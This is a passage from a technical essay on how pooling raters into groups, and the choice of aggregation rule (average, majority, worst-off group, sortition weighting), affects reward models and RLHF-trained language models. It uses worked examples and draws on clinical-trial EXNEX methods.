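Pooling raters within groups improves the estimates only if the groups are roughly right. If they are wrong, some raters' estimates move towards an average that represents them poorly. Which raters are affected, and in which direction their estimates move, depends on how the grouping is wrong.

### A rater unlike their recorded group

In the harm-rating example, the majority's true means average 45 and the minority's average 70. Suppose the records put a rater in the minority, but the rater's four ratings average 44. The record may be wrong, or the rater may disagree with most of the group. With one exchangeable prior for everybody, the estimate of the rater's true mean is $\tfrac23\times44+\tfrac13\times50=46$. With the group prior, it is $\tfrac12\times44+\tfrac12\times70=57$, which is 13 points above the rater's own average. More ratings would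 largely correct this. If 100 ratings averaged 44, the two estimates would be 44.1 and 45.0.

The estimates always err towards the recorded group's mean. Suppose many people recorded as minority members have true means distributed like the majority's. With four ratings each, the group prior gives them an expected squared error of 206, compared with 58 under the single exchangeable prior and 100 for their raw averages. This extra error comes from the ecological fallacy that Orlikowski and colleagues warn about. The group mean is a reasonable starting point for someone who has rated nothing, but here the prior gives it too much weight.

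A misplaced rater also affects the rest of the group. If one of 20 minority raters has a true mean of 45 instead of 70, the group's average drops by 1.25 points, and so does the prior mean for the other 19.

### Small groups merged into one

Homan and colleagues merged seven raters into a race category called "Other" to preserve anonymity. Four were Middle Eastern or North African, one identified as Other, and two preferred not to report their race. The model gave all seven one shared effect, which put their odds of withholding a "safe" rating at 2.6 times those of White raters, with a 96% probability that their odds were higher.

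The merger probably had little effect on the estimates for these seven people, because raters in the study judged about 400 conversations each on average and every rater had a personal intercept. It matters more for people outside the sample. A new Middle Eastern rater and a new rater who declines to answer the question would get the same prediction, even though people who decline to answer don't necessarily share a background.

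Suppose that on the harm scale the four Middle Eastern or North African raters came from a population averaging 70 and the other three from one averaging 45. The merged mean would be $(4\times70+3\times45)/7=59.3$. The starting estimate for a new rater would be 10.7 points too low if the rater came from the first population and 14.3 points too high if the rater came from the second. The error is larger for the population with fewer raters in the merged group because it contributes less to the mean.

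Merging can still be the better choice, because an average based on four people is very uncertain, however many conversations each has judged. If raters' true means have a standard deviation of 10 within each population, as in the harm-rating example, merging makes both averages more accurate when the populations differ by less than about 7.6 points, and less accurate when they differ by more. Seven raters are too few to tell which case applies. Anonymity is a good reason not to publish separate results for four people, but a developer could still keep the categories separate inside the model and partially pool them.

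The study's Indigenous category raises the same problem. Its ten raters could include American Indians, Alaska Natives, Mexican Indigenous people, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the category lumps together people with very different languages, cultures and experiences.

### An omitted interaction

A model can have the right categories and still combine them wrongly. An additive model adjusts for race and gender separately, so its estimated difference between women and men is the same in every racial group. In Homan and colleagues' data, Asian women reported fewer safety risks than Asian men, while White women reported more than White men.

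The 104 raters who judged the lynching-tree conversation included 9 Asian women, 12 Asian men, 16 White women and 9 White men. Suppose their average harm scores were 40, 50, 60 and 50. An additive model fitted to these averages, with each weighted by its number of raters, gives:

| | Raters | True average | Additive estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 9 | 40 | 46.0 | +6.0 |
| Asian men | 12 | 50 | 45.5 | −4.5 |
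| White women | 16 | 60 | 56.6 | −3.4 |
| White men | 9 | 50 | 56.0 | +6.0 |

Gender makes a ten-point difference in each racial group, but the model estimates that women score only 0.6 points higher than men, so gender looks irrelevant. In any two-by-two table like this one, the size of the error in each cell is inversely proportional to the number of raters in it, so the errors are largest for the smallest combinations of race and gender.

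In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) found something similar in the real ratings from these 104 people. For each group, they divided its members' agreement with one another by their agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means the members share a distinctive view. Neither age nor gender gave a significant result by itself, and the ratio for White raters as a whole (0.91) wasn't significant either. But the ratio was 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women. It was lowest for Asian women, at 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders much more than with one another. A developer who treated Asian women as a group with a common opinion would therefore make the first mistake described above. These results need some caution because the researchers tested many groups, and after they corrected for that, White men were the only race-and-gender combination whose ratio remained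 significant.

### Too few inferred groups

When a developer infers the groups from the judgments, the commonest risk is to allow for too few. Suppose 60% of raters have true means around 40, 30% around 60 and 10% around 80, but the model has only two groups. The best fit usually merges whichever groups cost least to merge. For groups with shares $p$ and $q$ whose means are $g$ apart, merging adds

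$$\frac{pq}{p+q}\,g^2$$

to the average squared error. That is 80 for the two larger groups and 30 for the two smaller ones, so the two smaller groups merge, with a mean of 65. The middle group's prior mean rises by 5 points, and the smallest group's falls by 15. The largest group is unaffected, and the average over all raters is still 50, so a developer who looks only at the overall average will notice nothing.

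Using each rater's own ratings reduces the error caused by wrong grouping. If raters' true means have a variance of 100 within each original group, their variance in the merged group is 175. The estimate for a rater with a true mean of 80 and four ratings then averages 74.5, which is 5.5 points too low instead of 15.

How well a mixture model works can depend on whether it has the right number of groups. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) uses a two-component mixture to recover two annotators' separate preferences from comparisons without annotator identifiers. Because the number of components matched the number of annotators, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the number is wrong.

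*Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows for indefinitely many groups, so the number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance. If raters are added one at a time, each joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the 101st rater has a 1 in 101 chance of starting a new group before the model takes any ratings into account. A rater with unusual views can still end up in a new group if their judgments are consistent, but if they have given few ratings, the model will probably put them in one of the large groups.

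### Letting a rater stand alone

Statisticians who design clinical trials have a remedy for the first mistake. A basket trial tests one drug on patients with several diseases, often cancers that share a genetic mutation. Each disease forms a "basket", which may have only a dozen patients, so the analysis usually pulls the baskets' response rates towards one another. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, were concerned that this shrinks the estimates for unusual baskets too much. They proposed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, in which each basket may belong with the others or stand alone. For raters it would be

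$$\theta_i \sim \begin{cases}\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2) & \text{with probability } \pi_i,\\ \text{Normal}(m_i,v_i) & \text{with probability } 1-\pi_i.\end{cases}$$

The ratings help to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which all members of the group share. For a rater modelled alone, the modeller chooses $m_i$ and $v_i$ in advance, so the other raters' ratings do not affect the estimate for that rater, and that rater's ratings do not affect the estimates for the others.

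For the misplaced rater, let the group prior have mean 70 and variance 100, as before. Let the standalone prior have mean 50 and variance 400, and give the two equal prior odds. The average of four ratings has a sampling variance of 100. If the rater belongs to the group, that average comes from a normal distribution with mean 70 and variance $100+100=200$. If not, it comes from one with mean 50 and variance $400+100=500$. The odds of belonging are the prior odds times the ratio of these two densities at the observed average of 44:

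$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{200}}\,e^{-(44-70)^2/400}}{\frac{1}{\sqrt{500}}\,e^{-(44-50)^2/1000}}=\frac{0.0130}{0.0431}=0.30,$$

which is a probability of 23%. The estimate would be 57 if the rater belonged to the group, and $0.8\times44+0.2\times50=45.2$ if not. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

$$0.23\times57+0.77\times45.2\approx48.$$

For the minority rater whose four ratings average 80, the same calculation gives odds of 3.0 and a probability of 75%. The two possible estimates are 75 and 74, so the combined estimate is 74.8. The mixture lowers the misplaced rater's estimate by nine points but hardly changes this one.

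However, the mixture also weakens the group's support for genuine members whose few ratings happen to be low. Averaged over all genuine members, the expected squared error rises from 50 to about 62. For people recorded as minority members whose views resemble the majority's, it falls from 206 to about 90. With these numbers, the mixture reduces the total error only if more than about 9% of the group's recorded members are misplaced.

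The choice of standalone prior also matters. A modeller who wants to assume as little as possible might raise its variance from 400 to 1,000,000. But a prior that wide makes every particular value improbable, including 44, so the misplaced rater's probability of belonging jumps to 93% and the estimate goes back up to 56. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, using a similar mixture that combines a new trial with historical data. With a nearly unlimited variance, the historical data kept their full influence however badly they conflicted with the new results.

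A common way to avoid this is to give the standalone prior only as much information as one observation. The variance of 400 does this because it equals the noise variance of a single rating. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) reports that such a prior adapts faster when the two sources disagree. Ratta and colleagues show that a very wide prior can also work if the modeller adjusts the prior odds to compensate. In the example, a variance of 1,000,000 would give the misplaced rater the same 23% probability of belonging if the prior probability were about 2% instead of 50%.

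If the concern is that the records confuse two known groups, the majority's prior could replace the standalone one. With equal odds, the misplaced rater's estimate would then be about 46. Rohde (2023) notes in *exnexstan* that EXNEX can include several exchangeable groups, though such models can be hard to fit without enough data.

### What the trial simulations found

In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients. They set each method's threshold so that a basket would wrongly pass 10% of the time if the drug worked in none of them. When the drug worked in one basket, the error rate in the other four rose to 16.9% with the ordinary hierarchical model and to 11.8% with EXNEX. When it worked in several, the error rate reached 42.1% with the hierarchical model and 16.1%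 with EXNEX.

EXNEX therefore removed much, but not all, of the error that came from borrowing. It did worse when basket sizes varied. In one simulation the drug was ineffective only in the smallest basket, which had seven patients, and EXNEX wrongly classified it as effective there 27.6% of the time. Analysing every basket separately avoids the problem but detects fewer effective treatments. With equal baskets and a drug that worked in all of them, separate analysis detected the effect 88.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% for EXNEX.

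An unusual group's estimate is still pulled toward the others. Wojciekowski (2026), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, simulated four groups of patients with true response rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 50%. The estimated rate averaged 46.7% for the last group, which had ten patients, and 12.2% for the other group of ten, whose true rate was 10%.

The probability of belonging is also poor at detecting misfits when data are scarce. Daniells and colleagues reanalysed a real trial in which none of ten colorectal cancer patients had responded, while response rates in the other four baskets ranged from 13% to 40%. Every basket started with a 50% probability of belonging. The colorectal basket stayed at 50% and the others fell to between 36% and 42%, so these probabilities could not have identified colorectal as the unusual basket. The model still gave a lower estimate of the colorectal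 response rate than the hierarchical model did, 5.9% compared with 9.7%.

Daniells and colleagues propose setting the prior probabilities from the similarity of the baskets' results, after excluding any basket that differs too much from all the others. With equal baskets and the strictest cut-off, this kept the error rate at or below 11.2%. With unequal baskets, the same cut-off excluded nearly every basket, so the method gained little over separate analyses. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) lists several other ways to adjust the weights using the data.

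*Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (Schmitt and Baumann, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Each method was tuned to make as many correct decisions as possible across a range of simulated trials. The best prior probability of belonging for EXNEX was 0.8 or 0.9, which made EXNEX almost the same as the ordinary hierarchical model. In one set of trials, EXNEX averaged 4.170 correct decisions out of five and the hierarchical model averaged 4.164. When the drug worked in just one basket of ten patients, both detected the effect about 24% of the time. Tuning for the average case had removed most of the protection for unusual cases, and a developer who tunes for average accuracy across raters should expect the same loss.

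No published study appears to have applied EXNEX to raters. The nearest work uses Dirichlet processes. *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis* (2023) places one over the rater effects in a linear model, so raters can form clusters. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) does something similar and estimates the distribution of rater effects well, even when that distribution isn't normal. However, its rater effects only add to or subtract from the scores, so the model can represent a strict rater but not one who ranks items in a different order.

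These trial results may not carry over exactly to raters. A trial with five baskets gives very little information about how often baskets stand alone, so the modeller has to guess. A developer with hundreds of raters could probably estimate the share who stand alone from the data, along with the group's mean and variance. But the baskets in these simulations had at least seven patients each, while many raters contribute only a handful of judgments.

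### Permuting the group labels

A modeller can check whether a recorded label carries information by shuffling it. Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassign the raters' demographic profiles, keep each person's ratings together, and recalculate the measure of interest. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled profiles produce a result as extreme as the real one.

If we shuffled the race labels of the 48 Black and White raters for the lynching-tree conversation, the gap between the two groups would be at least as wide as the real one about 2.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the raters judged 350 conversations. Even if race made no difference in any conversation, results this unusual could turn up in as many as nine.

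It is important to shuffle people rather than single ratings, because shuffling single ratings ignores the dependence between ratings from the same person and would give false confidence. Maurer and colleagues show the same problem in a regression on their data on offensive comments. When the regression ignored which annotator had made each rating, it found a highly significant difference for Black annotators ($p=0.00004$). Adding an intercept for each annotator hardly changed the size of the difference, but its standard error more than tripled and $p$ rose to 0.24.

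*Exchangeability and Bayesian Inference* (2025) recommends a shuffle test before fitting any hierarchical model, and suggests that the test can reveal hidden subgroups without assumptions about how to divide the sample. But its example shuffles the labels of two known groups, which is impossible if nobody recorded the groups. A significant result is not a reason to abandon hierarchical models, since the modeller can add the group label as a predictor.

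The paper acknowledges that the test covers only the chosen statistic and is unreliable for small or unbalanced groups. A test of average scores would miss the difference between two groups that are equally strict but object to different things. Testing gender by itself would miss the interaction in the table above. The seven people in the "Other" category can be divided into four and three in only 35 ways, so even the most extreme split would occur by chance at least one time in 35. The test also cannot identify a misplaced individual, because two groups can differ clearly on average even when some members resemble the other group.

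### Predicting held-out raters

Another check is to fit the model without any ratings from some of the raters, then predict their judgments from their characteristics. If some of a person's ratings stay in, the model can learn that person's habits directly. Orlikowski and colleagues found that group layers did not help, but every annotator in their tests also had labels in the training data, so the result does not show whether groups would help to predict a newcomer's judgments.

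An average over held-out raters can hide an error that affects few people. Suppose that merging the "Other" category makes predictions 10.7 points too low for four raters out of 252, as in the earlier example. If the expected squared error is otherwise 100, it more than doubles for those four, but the average over everyone rises by less than 2%. Reporting the errors by group would help, although a figure based on four people is very noisy. And if the held-out raters come from the same recruitment pool as the others, testing on them can't reveal that the pool differs from the target population.

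### Comparing fit with and without the grouping

A modeller can also fit the model with and without the grouping and compare how well each version predicts new ratings from the same raters. Extra group parameters can improve or worsen predictions for reasons unrelated to the groups, so it is worth also fitting a version with random groups of the same sizes as a control, as Orlikowski and colleagues did.

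This comparison is weakest when each rater has supplied a lot of data, because the estimates for individual raters then absorb most of the differences between groups. Homan and colleagues' additive and interaction models predicted about equally well, even though including interactions changed the estimates of which raters found the conversations unsafe. Similar predictive scores therefore don't show that an interaction is absent, or that leaving it out would be harmless for new raters.

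When groups are inferred, the modeller can compare fits with two, three or more groups. If the score stops improving after two, there may be only two groups, or a third may be too small to detect, or its members may have given too few ratings each. As the earlier example of approval rates showed, a two-group model can fit three judgments per rater perfectly even when the population has three groups, and only more judgments from the same people would reveal the mistake.

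## How the choice changes the trained model

A better model of the raters helps users only if it changes what the trained system does. Whether it does depends largely on the aggregation rule, which turns estimates of many people's values into one training objective. Treating raters as exchangeable makes no difference to the result under some rules but determines which outputs the system produces under others.

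### Group averages after shrinkage

In the harm-rating example, the true means average 45 for the majority, who are 80% of raters, and 70 for the minority. If everyone gives four ratings and the developer uses one exchangeable prior, each estimate is two thirds the rater's own average and one third the overall mean of 50. The group averages become

$$\tfrac23\times45+\tfrac13\times50=46.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac23\times70+\tfrac13\times50=63.3.$$

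The average over all raters is still $0.8\times46.7+0.2\times63.3=50$, so shrinkage does not affect a developer who trains on the average score. But the estimated gap between the groups falls from 25 points to 16.7. Suppose the developer blocks any type of output that some group rates above 65. The minority's true mean of 70 should trigger the block, but the estimate of 63.3 does not. Each rater would have to give at least seven ratings before the estimate passed 65.

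The estimates also distort the results of rules that count individuals. In this example, 3.2% of raters have true means above 80, but only 0.8% of the estimates are that high.

A developer can avoid the mistake about groups by averaging the minority's raw ratings, which gives 70 apart from sampling error (a standard error of 3.2 points with 20 minority raters). Anyone applying the rule can do this, because the rule already requires knowing who belongs to which group. The damage occurs when one team shrinks the ratings and another team later uses the shrunken ratings to compare groups.

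The overall average stays at 50 only because everyone gave the same number of ratings. If majority raters gave four ratings each and minority raters only one, the minority's estimates would average 56.7 and the overall average would fall to 48.7, even if the developer knew that the true overall mean was 50. Standard reward-model training has this problem more directly because it adds up the loss over comparisons, so a person who made twelve counts three times as much as one who made four. Similarly, if minority raters gave twelve ratings each and majority raters four, the minority would supply 43% of the ratings and the plain average would be 55.7. If minority raters gave only one each, it would be 46.5.

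Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, prevent this, as LoRe does, by averaging the loss within each rater first:

$$L=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\in D_i}\ell_j.$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of rater $i$'s $N_i$ comparisons, $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights $w_i$. Equal weights give every rater the same influence, no matter how many comparisons they made.

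### Four aggregation rules

The main rules lead to different results in the Pell Grant example, where 80% of students gain 1 from other content and the 20% who are low-income gain 10 from the aid information. If the chatbot gives the aid information in a share $q$ of its answers, the majority gets an average utility of $1-q$ and low-income students get $10q$. To keep the arithmetic simple, this calculation ignores the penalty for straying from the reference model.

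An average-reward rule maximises $0.8(1-q)+0.2\times10q=0.8+1.2q$, so it sets $q$ to 1. A majority-label rule gives each comparison the label that most raters chose, so other content wins every time. A worst-off-group rule maximises the smaller of $1-q$ and $10q$, so it sets $q$ to $\tfrac1{11}$, where the two are equal. The developer can also give different users different answers by training separate models, or one model with settings.

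| Rule | Answers with aid information | Majority's utility | Low-income students' utility | What the developer must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | 0 | 10 | The average reward, in units comparable between people |
| Majority label | 0% | 1 | 0 | Which answer most people prefer |
| Worst-off group | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | Each group's reward, in comparable units and from a common zero |
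| Separate models | Depends on the user | 1 | 10 | Each user's or group's reward, and which one fits a new user |

The majority-label rule requires the least information. It needs several labels per item but no rater identifiers. The average-reward rule doesn't require raters' group memberships, but the average it uses can't be calculated from anonymous comparisons.

In this example, the worst-off-group rule leaves low-income students with much less than the average-reward rule does. Once the majority becomes the worse-off group, even a large gain for low-income students doesn't count. The rule is also sensitive to the zero point, as Shirali and colleagues describe. If all of the low-income students' rewards were higher by 1, a model trained under this rule would never offer the aid information.

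Shrinkage changes this rule in a way that is easy to work out. Let $R_u$ be group $u$'s true average reward from a policy and $\bar R$ the average over everyone. If the developer's estimate for each group gives weight $\omega$ to $R_u$ and the rest to $\bar R$, then

$$\min_u\big(\omega R_u+(1-\omega)\bar R\big)=\omega\min_u R_u+(1-\omega)\bar R.$$

The developer intends to help the worst-off group but is partly maximising the average. With $\omega=\tfrac23$, the best share of aid information in this example is still one eleventh. With $\omega=\tfrac13$, the weight for a single rating in the harm-rating example, the average dominates and the best share rises to 100%. The majority then gets nothing, even though the rule was meant to protect whichever group was worst off.

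### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the worst-off-group rule into language-model training from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$. The developer chooses the number of groups and infers them from data with rater identifiers, using a version of the EM algorithm that puts each rater entirely in one group. During training, a second algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

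They also prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group could have had, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group's share of the feedback shrinks. A group that is large in the population but supplies few comparisons is therefore a minority for this purpose. The new rule ignores group sizes, which protects small groups but also means that a spurious group produced by a clustering mistake could steer the training if its estimated reward were the lowest.

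In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while training with the new rule produced positive and short ones. These goals are compatible, so the test did not force the model to choose between the groups.

A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%. The researchers then trained language models for three pairs of groups and measured how often the trained models' answers beat the original model's. The minority's win rates were 45% or 46% with a single reward and a 10:1 ratio, and 56% to 60% with the worst-off-group rule.

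However, the worst-off-group models seem to have learned from raters split evenly between groups. Compared more fairly, with a single reward also trained on an even split, their lead for the same groups was only 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about seven points. The experiment is good evidence that under-representation harms a minority, but little evidence that the worst-off-group rule does better than balanced data.

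Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, compared rules more directly. They treated countries as groups and trained a Gemma model with about two billion parameters to predict or rank the answers that people in each country gave to survey questions. They started from a family of rules that includes the average and both extremes:

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

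The combined reward approaches the average of the groups' rewards as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the lowest reward as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, and the highest as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. They also tried an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose past scores were low. A country that scored 0.1 below another gets 2.7 times the other's weight.

The differences were often small, and many fairness scores were 0.98 or 0.99 under every rule. In one ranking task, taking the lowest reward served the worst-off country less well than the adaptive rule did, with the model matching that country's complete ranking on 28% of questions rather than 31%. Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule protects badly served groups best. But they report 0.61 as both the rule's average score and its worst-off country's score in the same task, which makes the claim hard to assess.

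The lowest-reward rule can backfire, plausibly because it takes the lowest reward separately for each question, whereas the evaluation uses the lowest country average over all questions. *APPA* (2026), which studies a similar adaptive method, defines the worst-off score as this lowest average. Suppose one policy gives country 1 rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 on two questions and gives country 2 rewards of 0.3 and 0.9, so both countries average 0.6. Another policy gives both countries 0.5 on both questions. A question-by-question rule selects the second policy because its lowest reward is 0.5 instead of 0.3, although both countries are worse off on average. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by averaging over prompts before they look for the worst-off group.

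### Changing the raters

Researchers can also test whether differences between raters matter by training otherwise similar models on different people's judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers that a language model without safety filtering had generated in response to prompts about gender. They used a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The ratings covered 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, with about three raters per pair.

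Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. These percentages are differences in odds, not in average ratings.

The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new answers from 0 to 1. Combining the seven models gave these differences:

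| Contrast in training data | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's feedback. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the political and racial differences were more than half as large as that increase.

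Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their feedback scored lower. This may be because generous raters approve answers that stricter raters would reject, so their feedback changes the model less. But GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard. It agreed with human experts on 85% of scores in a sample of 50 answers, which does not show that its scores match each group's idea of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues show that the choice of raters changes the trained model. To learn whether a group's feedback produces a model that suits that group better, they would need its members to rate the models' answers.

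Agreement within the groups was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. Training a model on liberals' feedback therefore still means pooling ratings from people who often disagree.

Sana and colleagues changed the mix of raters without splitting them into opposing groups. They used sortition, the kind of lottery that citizens' assemblies use to select representative panels. From the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons, they drew a panel of 145 that approximately matched the United States on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one model on the panel's comparisons. They trained another on comparisons from all 1,394 participants, weighting each person by their probability of being selected in the lottery, which works much like poststratification.

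GPT-5.2 judged how well the models' answers followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on weighted data beat the one trained on unweighted data 52.0% of the time, while the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The paper attributes these gains to representativeness, but it also proves that the weighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Better representation therefore cannot by itself explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. The panel supplied only a tenth of the comparisons, but both models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the weighted model. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the panel model's training, though the panel's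 lead over another small subset of raters shrank slightly.

The results could also be due to chance, because the main experiments used a single panel. The reported intervals account for variation in the questions but not in who was on the panel, and only 56 of its 145 members were based in the United States. The unweighted baseline also apparently gave prolific raters extra influence, which both new methods avoided, so even the two-point gain from weighting could come partly from that change.

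An overall score can also hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

### Changing how disagreement is combined

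Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they combined the toxicity ratings before training. Averaged over the seven models, toxicity changed by these amounts relative to the models without fine-tuning:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
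| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the most common rating for each answer. Some of this difference could be due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 separate ratings but at most 1,761 combined ones. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers, so the poor result for unanimous ratings may be due more to the small dataset than to consensus.

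Averaging likely did better than majority voting because there was often no majority, not because of data size, since both methods produce one label per answer. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three raters with five options often choose three different ones. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" label was often one person's rating, and majority voting gave results similar to using a single rater. The average also retains some information about how strongly people felt. Reducing the scale from five points to two weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198, which fits this second explanation.

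A rule that reduces toxicity by giving strict raters more influence does not necessarily improve representation, because permissive raters may consider the model worse. Still, the experiment shows that how disagreement is handled can affect a trained model more than whether the feedback comes from men or women.

### Effects found only in labels, reward models or votes

Several studies from 2026 measure what aggregation does before any language model is trained on the result. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. A typical difficulty is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two judges, so a rule that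 keeps only one would discard an answer with majority support.

That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of answers. If each verdict were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers reflected coherent points of view.

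Chua and colleagues also report that the first answer won 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14, although a majority of judges accepted each answer on 73 to 80 prompts. With only three judges, ties are common. If ties went to the answer listed first, judges who decided by coin toss would give that answer about 56 wins, so its lead may come from the tie-breaking.

The study covers only labels. A reward model can still score the second-choice answer almost as highly as the first when everyone accepts both, and a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point can keep giving both.

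Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested reward models with 60 simulated raters. A third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model for all the raters correctly predicted 46.9% of their choices, no better than guessing. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting a reward model to each raised this to 67.9%. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

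The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the group that pooling served best as the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so the imbalance must have another source, such as which preferences the simple reward model could represent. The researchers did not train a language model on these rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

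Freedman leaves the language model unchanged and applies the aggregation rule each time it answers a question. The model proposes several answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In her demonstration, each jury had 30 simulated jurors whose moral outlooks she designed to represent the 16th, 20th or 21st century. They voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

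When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed on one of three questions. On gender equality, two rules based on first choices picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule picked the 20th-century jury's. The choice of rule mattered more when the jurors differed more, but this is only an illustration, since it rests on three questions and invented jurors.

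Shrinkage could also change votes in Freedman's juries. A juror's ranking depends on the relative sizes of their weights for different moral concerns. Pulling the weights towards the population's mean changes those relative sizes and can make a dissenting juror vote with the majority, whereas halving all of the weights changes no votes. A developer who estimates each juror's weights from few judgments under one exchangeable prior could therefore assemble a varied jury and still get nearly uniform votes.

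### Separate models and settings

Training separate models avoids the need for one compromise answer, but pooling still affects new users. Under a single exchangeable prior, they all start with the same estimate, whatever group they belong to. Personalisation changes that estimate little until they have supplied enough judgments of their own.

A developer can also build one version of the model for each group. OpinionGPT does this with eleven small add-on modules, each trained on text from a different group, such as Germans, older people or conservatives. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares OpinionGPT with prompting. Describing a group in the prompt requires no extra training, but it may not reproduce the group's views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested such descriptions on reward models and found almost no statistically significant effects.

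*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that language models rated texts differently when asked to judge them as members of a described group, but the descriptions mostly moved all ratings up or down together. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the real group differed from the average. Some predictions still improved, because the models had rated texts as less polite than people did and almost any description raised their ratings. A developer who checked only whether accuracy improved could conclude that the models now represented a group's values when the descriptions had only corrected a general bias.

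## When equal treatment of raters is justified

Every aggregation rule gives each rater some weight, and equal weight is the obvious default. A developer might choose it because nothing distinguishes one rater from another, which is a reason to treat them as exchangeable. Or the developer might think everyone has a right to an equal say, which is a reason for what voting theorists call anonymity.

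### Exchangeability and anonymity

Suppose that $n$ people vote between two options, and let $v_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on which option person $i$ votes for. A voting rule $f$ turns the votes into a decision. It is anonymous if

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_n)=f(v_{s(1)},\dots,v_{s(n)})$$

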